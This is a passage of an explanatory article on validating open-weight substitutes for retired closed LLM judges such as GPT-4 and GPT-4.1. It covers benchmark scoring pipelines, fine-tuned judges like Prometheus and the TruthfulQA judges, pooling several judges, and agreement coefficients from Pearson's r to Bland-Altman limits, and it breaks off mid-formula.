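# Replacing closed LLM judges with open-weight models: what correlation can and cannot validate

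## LLM judges and why closed ones have to be replaced

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. Researchers use one when no simple program can check the answer, as with a travel blog post or advice to a patient. People can also rate such answers, but this is slow and expensive. For AlpacaEval, a benchmark that tests chatbots on 805 instructions, a thousand judgments cost $300 from crowd workers and $13.60 from the GPT-4 judge.

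Many of the best-known benchmarks of this kind were built with a closed model as the judge. The owner of a closed model keeps its parameters (the numbers that training produced) on its own servers, sells access through an API (an interface for programs), and can alter the model or switch it off. Anyone can download, store and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so researchers often replace the closed *original judge* with an open-weight *substitute judge*. They defend the swap by showing that the new scores correlate with the old judge's scores or with human ratings. Whether that correlation justifies the swap depends on what the researchers wanted from it, and they tend to want several things at once.

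### One answer, from prompt to score

MT-Bench is an example of a benchmark that uses an LLM judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) built it from 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

A program pastes the question and one answer into a fixed prompt. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and give a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets. The model generates its reply under set decoding settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word. A parser then extracts the rating from the reply. The chatbot being tested answers two turns for each of 80 questions, and the average of the 160 ratings is its MT-Bench score. GPT-4 itself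 scores 8.99, and LLaMA-13B, an early open model, scores 2.61.

An LLM judge consists of a model, a prompt, decoding settings and a parser, and changing any of them can change the scores. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials on math questions. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each problem first and added its solution to the prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The parser matters too. Vicuna-13B, an open model they tried as a cheaper judge, often named the better answer in a plain sentence instead of using the required format. The parser could not read 22.5% to 78.8% of its verdicts, depending on the prompt.

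Those last two tests used the other common design, in which the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. AlpacaEval 2 also works this way. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each answer with a fixed baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark uses the probability that the judge assigns to each verdict, so a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one. The average over the 805 instructions is the chatbot's win rate. One problem with comparison is that the order of the answers affects the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. They therefore asked twice, once in each order, and counted a contradiction as a tie. AlpacaEval randomizes the order.

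Changing the judge affects the two designs differently. A judge that is one point harsher on everything lowers every MT-Bench score but changes no pairwise comparisons. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues wrote that absolute scores would probably fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changed. Their objection to pairwise comparison was that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems.

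HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, scores a single answer against several criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria for what a good reply should contain or avoid, and GPT-4.1 marks each one as met or not met. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the same grader to the medical summaries that Google shows above its search results. The 3,474 summaries had 41,180 criteria in total, and each criterion required a separate request to GPT-4.1.

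### The judges that OpenAI has switched off

OpenAI sells its models as dated snapshots and eventually withdraws them. Its list of withdrawals, *Deprecations*, shows that gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-1106-preview (the first GPT-4 Turbo) shut down on 26 March 2026. In April OpenAI announced that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and the first GPT-4o snapshot would shut down on 23 October. *OpenAI API models*, a community tracker on endoflife.date, lists GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo as ended on that day. The schedule OpenAI had posted by November gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the later GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

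These dates cover the judges used in much of the field. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), a software package for running such benchmarks with any judge, lists the original judge of each benchmark it supports. *Health-SCORE* (2026) confirms that HealthBench's judge is GPT-4.1. Arena-Hard, in the table below, consists of difficult prompts from a public chatbot site, and m-Arena-Hard is its translation into 23 languages.

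| Benchmark | Original judge | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (examples in the 2023 paper) | gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 |
| MT-Bench (default setting) | gpt-4, by 2026 an alias of gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| m-Arena-Hard v2.0 | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 |
| m-Arena-Hard v0.1 | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 |
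| Arena-Hard v2.0 (default setting) | gpt-4.1 | 14 January 2027 |
| HealthBench | gpt-4.1 | 14 January 2027 |

MT-Bench has two rows because its judge has not always been the same model. In the main text, Zheng and colleagues call it only "GPT-4". In an appendix, they name gpt-4-0314 as the source of their examples and add that these "may not be fully reproducible with future GPT-4 versions". Anyone who ran the default setting in early 2026 got a later snapshot, still called GPT-4. OpenAI also put AlpacaEval 2's judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, on the October list, but a developer in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* pointed out that it had already been removed in March.

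All of these dates are for the API, which benchmarks use. ChatGPT dropped GPT-4o months earlier, on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). When a provider retires a closed model, it also retires the models that customers fine-tuned from it, so a group that trained its own judge this way loses it too. The classic case is the fine-tuned GPT-3 judge of the benchmark TruthfulQA.

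OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave six months for GPT-4 but only three for GPT-4.1, in a notice dated 14 October 2026. *Does the Citation Matter?* appeared that same month with 41,180 GPT-4.1 verdicts. OpenAI says that developers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model through its sales team. That might suit a company whose product depends on the model, but it is not much use to a student who wants to check one table in a paper.

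The simplest response is to switch to the successor that OpenAI recommends, which for GPT-4.1 is GPT-6 Luna, but this also changes the judge and needs the same validation as switching to an open-weight model. The successor will also have its own shutdown date. A newer release is not reliably a better judge, either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) kept the answers fixed on four datasets, compared successive API releases of the MiniMax M2 family as judges, and found no robust gain from one release to the next. Sometimes the old method cannot run on the newer model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature and returns no log probabilities. AlpacaEval 2 needs those log probabilities to compute its preferences.

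### Silent changes, cost and confidential data

Retirements come with a date, but Lushtaku and colleagues also worry about silent updates, in which the model behind a name changes and nobody outside the company knows. Outsiders can hardly document such a change directly, but announced changes show how it could happen. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It kept both models' names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI also regularly points the alias chat-latest at whatever model ChatGPT currently uses.

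A dated snapshot is safer than an alias, and a little evidence suggests that one snapshot held steady. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated part of HealthBench's original check, which compares GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians. On a sample of 3,000 responses, agreement measured by macro-F1 was 0.707, compared with 0.709 in the original. (Macro-F1 averages accuracy-like scores for "met" and "not met" so that the more common verdict does not dominate.) This is reassuring about average agreement, but individual verdicts could still have flipped in both directions and cancelled out.

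Cost used to be the strongest everyday reason to switch. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, put the price of judging one model at $10 on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval 2 and $25 on Arena-Hard. At that price, testing a hundred versions of a model on Arena-Hard would have cost $2,500. The AlpacaEval documentation from that period lists $5.50 per thousand judgments for a GPT-4 Turbo judge and $0.40 for the open-weight Llama 3 70B.

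By August 2026 the price gap had mostly closed. In the price comparison by Lushtaku and colleagues, the cheapest judge was an open one, Gemma 4 31B, at $0.25 per thousand judgments. But the open-weight Qwen3.5 122B cost $4.16, more than ten times as much as the closed GPT-5.4 nano at $0.36. An open judge is therefore no longer necessarily cheaper, and any saving depends on which two models one compares. Judging can still cost more than the work being judged. In one test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a method for profiling models on particular applications, 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the file conversions they were judging.

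The remaining reason is confidentiality. A judge prompt contains the full answer and usually the conversation that led to it. If that conversation comes from patient records, sending it to an API discloses it to another company, whereas a hospital can run an open-weight judge on its own machines. This is less of an obstacle for some institutions than it was. Since 5 October 2026, administrators of eligible organisations have been able to accept OpenAI's standard agreement under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, in their account settings. An open-weight judge also avoids the disclosure only if the hospital runs it itself. Lushtaku and colleagues got most of their judgments through OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests on to hosted models, and a hospital that did the same would still be sending its data to another company.

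### Repeatability, fidelity and validity

A researcher who replaces a judge may want any of three properties. *Repeatability* means a judge gives the same input the same score each time it runs. *Fidelity* means the substitute gives the scores that the original judge gave or would have given. *Validity* means the scores measure the quality that researchers say they measure.

An arithmetic question from Zheng and colleagues shows how much repeatability, fidelity and validity can differ. A man buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which makes $280. Assistant A answered $115 and Assistant B answered $295. GPT-4, as the judge, calculated the three subtotals correctly but added them up to $295 and declared B the winner. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question on its own, it answered $280. An open-weight substitute that picked A every time would have perfect repeatability. It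 would have no fidelity on this item, because GPT-4 picked B, and no validity, because both totals are wrong and neither answer deserves to win. A substitute that picked B every time would have fidelity but would still be wrong.

Open weights mostly help with repeatability. Nobody can retire or quietly alter a file that a researcher has stored, which removes the two problems peculiar to closed judges. Some randomness between runs can remain even at temperature 0, where one judge in *Beyond Leaderboards* changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items. A perfectly steady open judge could still be a bad one, because stable scores do not by themselves establish agreement with people (*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, 2026). *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for LLM judges, lists under reproducibility whether the judge is proprietary and whether the researchers offer an open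 alternative, and it has a separate question on whether they assess the validity of the scores.

Correlation studies mostly address the other two properties, fidelity and validity. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Correlation with the original judge's scores is evidence about fidelity, and correlation with human ratings is evidence about validity, to the extent that one trusts the ratings. Neither shows that a second run would give the same scores.

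In practice, the arguments tend to be made together. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which studies methods for putting a model's internal states into words, needed a judge for a large number of texts. It compared five candidates and chose the open-weight Qwen3-32B, citing the price of proprietary APIs and the difficulty of reproducing results with them. In support, it reported rank correlations of 0.873 to 0.881 among Qwen3-32B, the larger open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and the closed GPT-4.1 mini. The choice looks sensible, but the reasons for it are price and reproducibility. The correlation with GPT-4.1 mini is evidence of fidelity to that judge, whose own validity is a separate question.

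GPT-4.1 mini is also among the models that shut down on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody without a deal for dedicated capacity can use it to score new texts, and researchers can compare a substitute only with saved scores. The same applies to HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1. In early December 2026, a researcher who wanted to test a substitute against GPT-4.1 on new answers had about six weeks left.

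## How an open-weight substitute is made

Researchers mainly make open-weight substitutes by giving the original judge's prompt to an open model, training an open model to judge, or combining the verdicts of several open judges. The method determines what the substitute takes from the original judge, which might be its instructions, its verdicts or the human labels behind it.

### Keeping the prompt and swapping the model

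The simplest method requires no training. A researcher replacing GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench downloads an open-weight model and runs it with the same grading prompt, temperature and reply parser. The substitute uses the same written criteria and 1-to-10 scale, but this does not copy GPT-4's way of applying them. The prompt does not define how a 6 differs from a 7, so the distinction depends on each model's training.

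In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) found that early open models with no training as judges often ignored the required format, so the researchers reran each request until they got a readable score. Even then, the scores that Llama-2-Chat 13B gave to answers on MT-Bench questions had a Pearson correlation of −0.042 with GPT-4 Turbo's. Pearson's correlation is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The newer Mixtral 8x7B reached 0.551 in the same test, and the closed Claude 3 Opus reached 0.717.

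Modern models mostly follow the format, but the same prompt can still work much better with one model than with another. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, studied whether language models stay faithful to the facts in their input when those facts are false. To build a judge that scores faithfulness from 1 to 5, they labelled 540 outputs by hand, tuned the judge prompt on these with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, and tested the finished prompt with several models on 108 further outputs. They measured agreement with the human labels by weighted kappa, where 0 means chance agreement, 1 means perfect agreement and large errors count more than small ones. DeepSeek scored only 0.350, although they had tuned the prompt with it. Kimi K3 scored 0.711, GPT-5.6 Sol up to 0.750 and Claude Opus 5 0.755.

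The choice of judge also changed the finding. On the same outputs, the measured penalty for false input was 0.177 points with DeepSeek as the judge and 0.049 with Kimi K3, so the researchers would have reported an effect more than three times as large if they had used DeepSeek. Copying a prompt word for word therefore does not preserve the measurement. A researcher can retune the prompt for the new model and set aside some labelled answers to test it, but the substitute then differs from the original in its instructions as well as its model.

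One technical advantage of swapping the model is that researchers can get the probabilities AlpacaEval 2 needs from a model on their own machine, whereas GPT-6 Astra does not expose them.

### Training on a closed judge's outputs: Prometheus

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples of one task. If the examples come from the original judge, the substitute can learn tendencies of that judge that no prompt describes. The best-known early attempt is *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin et al., 2023), which trained an open judge on data from GPT-4. The goal was to score an answer against any criterion a user wrote, such as whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss.

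The researchers began by writing 50 rubrics, each with a criterion and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 rubrics and wrote 20 matching instructions for each. For every instruction, GPT-4 then wrote five answers, one meant to earn each score, with feedback justifying the score. It also wrote another top-scoring answer as a reference. This produced 100,000 graded answers, 20,000 at each score. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to read the instruction, answer, rubric and reference, then write feedback followed by a score.

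In this procedure GPT-4 was given a grade and wrote an answer to fit it, rather than grading an existing answer. This explains an odd result on the test set, which the researchers built in the same way. Scores from Prometheus 13B had a correlation of 0.86 with the intended grades, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4 when it graded the same answers without being given those grades. Kim and colleagues give much the same explanation, and add that a model tends to do well on data like its training data.

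Results on answers from ordinary chatbots were much weaker. Here the researchers compared Prometheus 13B with scores that GPT-4 gave in the normal way:

| Questions from | Llama-2-Chat 13B before training | Prometheus 13B | GPT-4 run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Bench | 0.211 | 0.466 | 0.925 |
| MT-Bench | −0.020 | 0.473 | 0.952 |
| FLASK | 0.265 | 0.467 | 0.835 |

Training clearly helped, but randomness in GPT-4's scores cannot explain the remaining gap, because GPT-4's repeated scores agreed with each other far more closely. Kim and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from a mismatch in instructions. Their training instructions were long and detailed, while the benchmarks mostly contain short questions.

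The 0.473 in the MT-Bench row measures fidelity to GPT-4 under the Prometheus grading scheme. The researchers took the benchmark's questions but wrote their own rubrics, used a scale from 1 to 5 and graded only the last turn of each conversation. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well Prometheus would recover published MT-Bench scores, which came from a different prompt and scale.

The main result was a correlation with human raters of 0.897 for Prometheus and 0.882 for GPT-4. The comparison used 45 answers, each with its own rubric, and excluded coding and math. With so few items, a difference of 0.015 gives no reason to prefer either judge. Prometheus also depends heavily on reference answers. When the researchers trained the 7B version without them, its correlation on Prometheus's own test set fell from 0.860 to 0.642. Anyone who uses Prometheus for a benchmark that lacks reference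 answers has to write them first.

Prometheus 2 added pairwise comparison. Kim, Suk and colleagues took the five graded answers to each instruction and formed all ten possible pairs. The existing grades determined the winner of each pair, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote new feedback comparing the two answers. The researchers then trained one copy of an open model to score single answers and another copy to compare pairs, and merged the two. In the simplest form of merging, every parameter of the final model is a weighted average:

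θ_final = α · θ_score + (1 − α) · θ_pair

Here θ_score and θ_pair are the parameters of the two trained copies, and α sets the balance between them. The released judges use a refinement of this formula. With Mixtral 8x7B as the base, the merged judge had an average correlation of 0.670 with GPT-4 Turbo across three benchmarks. Training a single model on both tasks at once gave 0.595, below the 0.625 from training on scoring alone.

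Kim and colleagues also reported that their judge's scores on FLASK had a correlation of 0.555 with those of human raters, compared with 0.449 for the first Prometheus and 0.679 for GPT-4 Turbo. Their judge therefore closed about half of the gap between the other two. They acknowledge that training the judge to give a score from 1 to 5 or pick one of two answers makes it less able to do anything else. It can't readily produce MT-Bench's ten-point ratings or HealthBench's checklist verdicts.

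### Training on human labels: TruthfulQA

If the original judge was trained on human labels, a researcher can train the substitute on those same labels without using the closed judge. One such judge scores answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used human evaluation for their main results in *TruthfulQA*, but because it was expensive, they also fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters to label answers as true or false. Its training data contained about 6,900 reference answers that they had written and 15,500 answers from language models, with a human label for each. On answers from models absent from the training data, it agreed with the human labels 90% to 96% of the time.

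The judge ran on OpenAI's Curie engine, which OpenAI had taken down by 8 February 2024. The Allen Institute for AI (allenai on Hugging Face) trained two replacements from the open-weight Llama 2 7B. A program gives the truthfulness judge a question and an answer followed by "True:", and the judge continues with "yes" or "no". It gives "no" for the claim that Denver Airport lies underneath the city of Denver. The second judge works the same way but checks whether an answer is informative. It is needed because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a chatbot that never answered a question would get a perfect score for truthfulness.

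These substitutes inherit the human standard, including its conventions and mistakes. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to check 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with their reference answer on 7, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreements were the researcher's errors. The substitutes do not inherit the GPT-3 judge's verdicts, because two judges can learn from the same labels, reach the same accuracy and still be wrong about different answers. Training on human labels is therefore meant to produce validity, and any fidelity to the old judge is a by-product.

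The Allen Institute published its validation results along with its training code. An outside group, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), later tested the truthfulness judge on newer chatbots. *Truth Knows No Language*, their paper, reports that the judge had achieved results similar to the GPT-3 judge's. The group hand-labelled 400 English answers from Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the judge's agreement with those labels was a kappa of 0.71. That is good for a judge tested on models that did not exist when its training data was collected.

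However, the institute intends the judges for new models answering TruthfulQA's fixed set of questions, and warns that they may fail on new prompts. Even translating the questions can make a judge less reliable. Calvo Figueras and colleagues' translations kept the same content, but kappa fell to 0.65 in Spanish, 0.60 in Catalan, 0.56 in Galician and 0.20 in Basque.

### Where fine-tuned judges fall behind

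The main criticism of fine-tuned judges is that this narrowness is typical of them. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran four open judges on one another's test sets. The judges were Prometheus; JudgeLM, trained on GPT-4's verdicts; PandaLM, trained on GPT-3.5's; and Auto-J, which can both compare and score answers. The table gives accuracy or agreement in percent for the first three test sets and Pearson's correlation for the last. Bold marks each judge's result on its own test set.

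| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | **82.4** | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | **69.0** | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | **53.6** | 0.614 |
| Prometheus 13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | **0.864** |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

On their own test sets, the open-weight judges have mixed results against GPT-4, though *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025, Findings of ACL version) summarises them as high performance that can even surpass GPT-4. Only Prometheus clearly beats GPT-4, on a test set where GPT-4 has to predict the grade each response was generated to earn when GPT-4 wrote it. JudgeLM comes within two points of GPT-4 on labels that GPT-4 wrote. PandaLM is almost seven points behind GPT-4 on its own test set, and Auto-J also scores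 higher there than PandaLM does.

The judges do much worse on tests they weren't trained for, although the table exaggerates the problem for Prometheus. The first three tests involve choosing the better of two answers, and Prometheus learned only to score one at a time. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores, its accuracy on the JudgeLM test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. Much of its failure was therefore due to the format, but it was still 30 points behind GPT-4. On human comparisons of MT-Bench's two-turn conversations, the four judges scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

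The most worrying results come from LLMBar, a test that pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that does not. In four of its five parts, the wrong answer is the more polished or detailed one. GPT-4 picked the right answer in 64% to 77% of these pairs, depending on the part. The fine-tuned judges picked it in only 17% to 47%, below the 50% expected by chance, because they were choosing the better-looking answer. Such a judge's scores could still correlate well with human ratings on an ordinary test set, where good answers also tend to look good.

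A researcher cannot easily fix these judges with a better prompt. When Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J to check answers for factual errors, it was right 58.3% of the time, compared with 59.6% with its usual prompt, which does not mention factual errors. They also told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, but both models kept to the output format from their training.

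Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned the language models into classifiers for one task. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, which is about a twentieth of the size and cannot write feedback, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on the JudgeLM test, about a point below JudgeLM, and 0.835 on the Prometheus test. It did badly only on the Auto-J test, possibly because many of those texts were too long for it. On the Prometheus test, the predictions of DeBERTa and two versions of the open model Vicuna correlated above 0.95 with one another but only about 0.63 with GPT-4's. When the training data is this specific, the substitute's behavior seems to depend more on the dataset than on the base model or the judge whose outputs the dataset contains.

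The proposed remedy was to keep GPT-4 for the difficult cases. The fine-tuned judge handles the half of the items on which it is most confident, and GPT-4 handles the rest. With JudgeLM, this raised average accuracy over four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% of GPT-4 alone. This halves the bill, but it still requires the closed judge, so it doesn't help anyone whose judge is about to shut down.

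### Newer open judges

All four judges in that comparison came from 2023 and had at most 13 billion parameters. Open models have since improved, both as bases for fine-tuning and as judges without special training. The Prometheus 2 results were an early sign of this, because almost all of its skill at picking the better of two MT-Bench answers came from its base model, Mixtral. When humans clearly preferred one answer, Prometheus 2 picked it 72.0% of the time, and Mixtral without judge training picked it 71.4% of the time.

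Calvo Figueras and colleagues measured how much a newer base model improves the TruthfulQA judges. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on the same English data and got a kappa of 0.48 in Basque, compared with 0.20 for the Llama 2 judge. Adding machine translations of the training data raised kappa to 0.60 in Basque and at least 0.70 in the other four languages. In English, the best new judge reached 0.74, only slightly above the old judge's 0.71. The newer model and the extra data mostly widened the range of inputs the judge could handle.

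A judge can also be less reliable on new chatbots even when the questions stay the same. A companion judge for informativeness agreed well with humans on answers from a base model (kappa 0.78), but the informativeness judges that Calvo Figueras and colleagues tried did very badly on chatbots trained to follow instructions. Those chatbots almost never give uninformative answers, and the judges often missed the few that existed.

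General-purpose open models now do well as judges without fine-tuning, at least on narrow questions. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, uses the open-weight Qwen3-32B to decide whether an answer is correct, given a reference answer. Qwen matched the human label on 278 of 300 items and agreed with the closed GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of them. *FACTUM* (2026), a study of false citations, used Llama 3.1 70B for the similarly narrow task of judging whether sources support what a model has written. On 100 of these judgments, Llama's average kappa with two human assessors was 0.68, compared with 0.71 between the assessors.

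These results answer part of the criticism, because they show that a current open model can come close to human agreement on a yes-or-no check against a reference or a source. But the polished writing that misled older judges on LLMBar has little chance to influence such a check, so the results do not show that an open model can grade a travel blog post as GPT-4 did.

The evidence for newer specialised judges also comes from the tasks they were built for. *When Slower Isn't Truer* (2025) introduces TruthfulJudge, which checks whether answers about images are true. Its agreement with human evaluators was 0.89 to 0.91, while the other models in the comparison accepted nearly a third of the false answers. This margin is impressive, but the 2023 judges also did well on the tasks they were built for, so it doesn't show how well TruthfulJudge would do on others.

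### Pooling several judges

The remaining method is to run several open judges on every item and combine their verdicts, without changing any model's parameters. Each judge gets the same question and answer, and a program takes the mean score or the majority verdict. If the researcher keeps the closed judge's prompt, the pool uses the criteria in that prompt. Otherwise, the combined verdict reflects a mix of the individual judges' default tendencies.

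The rule for combining verdicts can decide the result. Suppose three judges score answers X and Y from 1 to 10:

| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Judge 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Judge 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Mean | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Median | 7 | 7 |

Two of the three judges prefer Y, so Y wins by majority. X wins on the mean, because Judge 3 uses more of the scale and its five-point difference outweighs the two one-point differences. X and Y tie on the median. A researcher can reduce Judge 3's influence by rescaling each judge's scores to the same average and spread, but this requires many scores from each judge. The researcher also needs to decide in advance what happens when one judge returns no readable score, or when the three verdicts are X, Y and a tie. Otherwise, the researcher can pick whichever rule gives the most favorable correlation.

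Pooling judges cancels errors in opposite directions, such as when one judge is too generous to an answer and another is too harsh, but it can't remove an error that all the judges share. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) compared a majority vote of LLM judges with a majority vote of human annotators for three chatbots on three sets of questions. The LLM vote gave the chatbot a lower accuracy than the human vote in eight of the nine cases and the same accuracy in the ninth, whereas independent errors would have fallen on both sides. Most of the differences were a few points or less, but on TruthfulQA the LLM judges gave Llama 3.1 70B 48% and the humans gave it 55%.

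Cancelling errors also pulls the pooled scores towards what the member models have in common, which may differ from how the original judge scored. If GPT-4 had an unusual bias towards some kind of answer, a good pool would remove that bias and so match GPT-4's scores less closely. Pooling is therefore better suited to improving scores than to continuing an old leaderboard.

A panel of judges also requires one run per judge, and it solves the problem of models being retired only if every member is open-weight. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a study of LLM juries, includes Claude 3.7 and three versions of Gemini alongside open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and Phi-4. A fixed panel that included any of the closed models would change as soon as the owner of one withdrew it.

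## The coefficients and what each one ignores

To test a substitute judge, researchers have it score responses that the original judge or human raters have already scored. They then use a coefficient to summarise how well the two sets of scores match, as a single number that is usually 1 for a perfect match. The common coefficients measure different things, so the same two sets of scores can produce a 1 on one coefficient and a 0 on another.

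Suppose an original judge gives each of ten responses a score out of 10, and a response needs a 7 to pass. A harsh substitute scores every response one point lower. An erratic substitute is also off by one point every time, but it scores half the responses too low and the other half too high.

| Judge | Scores for the ten responses |
|---|---|
| Original | 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| Harsh substitute | 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
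| Erratic substitute | 8, 9, 7, 8, 6, 7, 4, 5, 2, 3 |

### Three correlations

Pearson's r compares how far each score lies from its own judge's average. Here x stands for the original's scores, y for the substitute's, and a bar for an average:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The numerator is large when both judges place the same responses far above or far below their averages. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. If a judge takes one point off every score, its average also drops by one point, so r stays the same. Doubling every score doesn't change r either. The harsh substitute therefore has an r of 1, while the erratic one has 0.90.

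Spearman's ρ (rho) is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores, with tied responses sharing the average of the ranks they occupy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that ρ equals 1 whenever the two rankings match, even if the gaps between scores differ. If the harsh substitute gave the best response a 10 instead of an 8, ρ would stay at 1 but r would fall to 0.98.

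Kendall's τ (tau) looks at every possible pair of responses and counts how often the two judges put them in the same order. It has several versions. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, compare them, and the usual one is

τ_b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_y)]

C is the number of pairs that both judges put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. T_x is the number of pairs that only the original judge ties, and T_y is the number that only the substitute ties. Ten responses make 45 pairs. The harsh substitute orders 43 of them as the original does and ties the same two pairs, so its τ_b is 1. The erratic substitute puts 36 pairs in the same order as the original and 5 in the opposite order, which gives a τ_b of 0.72. Its r on the same scores is 0.90, so a τ from one paper and an r from another are not comparable.

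### Agreement and chance

Percentage agreement is the share of responses on which two judges give the same verdict. Both substitutes have 0% agreement with the original on exact scores and 80% on pass or fail. Some of that 80% would occur by luck, because two judges who passed responses at random would still agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

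κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge kept its own pass rate but chose at random which responses to pass. The original passes 50% of responses and the harsh substitute passes 30%. By chance they would both pass 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% and both fail 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The erratic substitute also has a kappa of 0.6, but it passes 50% of responses, as the original does, because it fails one response that the original passes and passes one that the original fails. Kappa is therefore a poor guide to whether a published pass rate will stay the same when the judge changes. Kappa also stays the same when a score changes without crossing the pass mark, so the harsh substitute could give a 1 to every response it fails and still have a kappa of 0.6.

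On the full ten-point scale, ordinary kappa counts an 8 in place of a 9 as the same error as a 1 in place of a 9. The harsh substitute's kappa is −0.14. Quadratically weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, and on that measure the substitute gets 0.91. The choice also matters on real data. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an LLM judge scored 135 examples on a five-level scale and matched the combined label of five experts on only 66.7% of them. Its quadratically weighted kappa was still 0.84, because all but two of its scores were within one level of the experts'.

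### Differences in points

Medical researchers have the same problem when they replace one instrument with another. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Across 17 people the readings had an r of 0.94, yet the meters differed by up to 80 litres per minute on the same person, which Bland and Altman considered clinically unacceptable. They objected to r because it measures whether two methods are related, and they would be surprised if two methods of measuring the same thing were not.

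Bland and Altman recommended reporting the average difference d and the standard deviation s of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between d − 2s and d + 2s, which they call the limits of agreement. For the harsh substitute, d is −1 and s is 0, so a researcher can recover every original score by adding a point. For the erratic substitute, d is 0 and the limits are about −2.1 and 2.1. Its scores match the originals on average, but no simple correction will fix the individual scores. The method is especially useful for replacing a judge because it gives the likely error in points and separates a correctable shift from scatter.

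Researchers who want a single number can use the concordance coefficient from Lawrence Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*. It measures how close the pairs of scores lie to the line on which both judges give the same score. VSNi, which makes the statistics package Genstat, writes it as Pearson's r times a penalty:

ρ_c = r · C_b, where C_b = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

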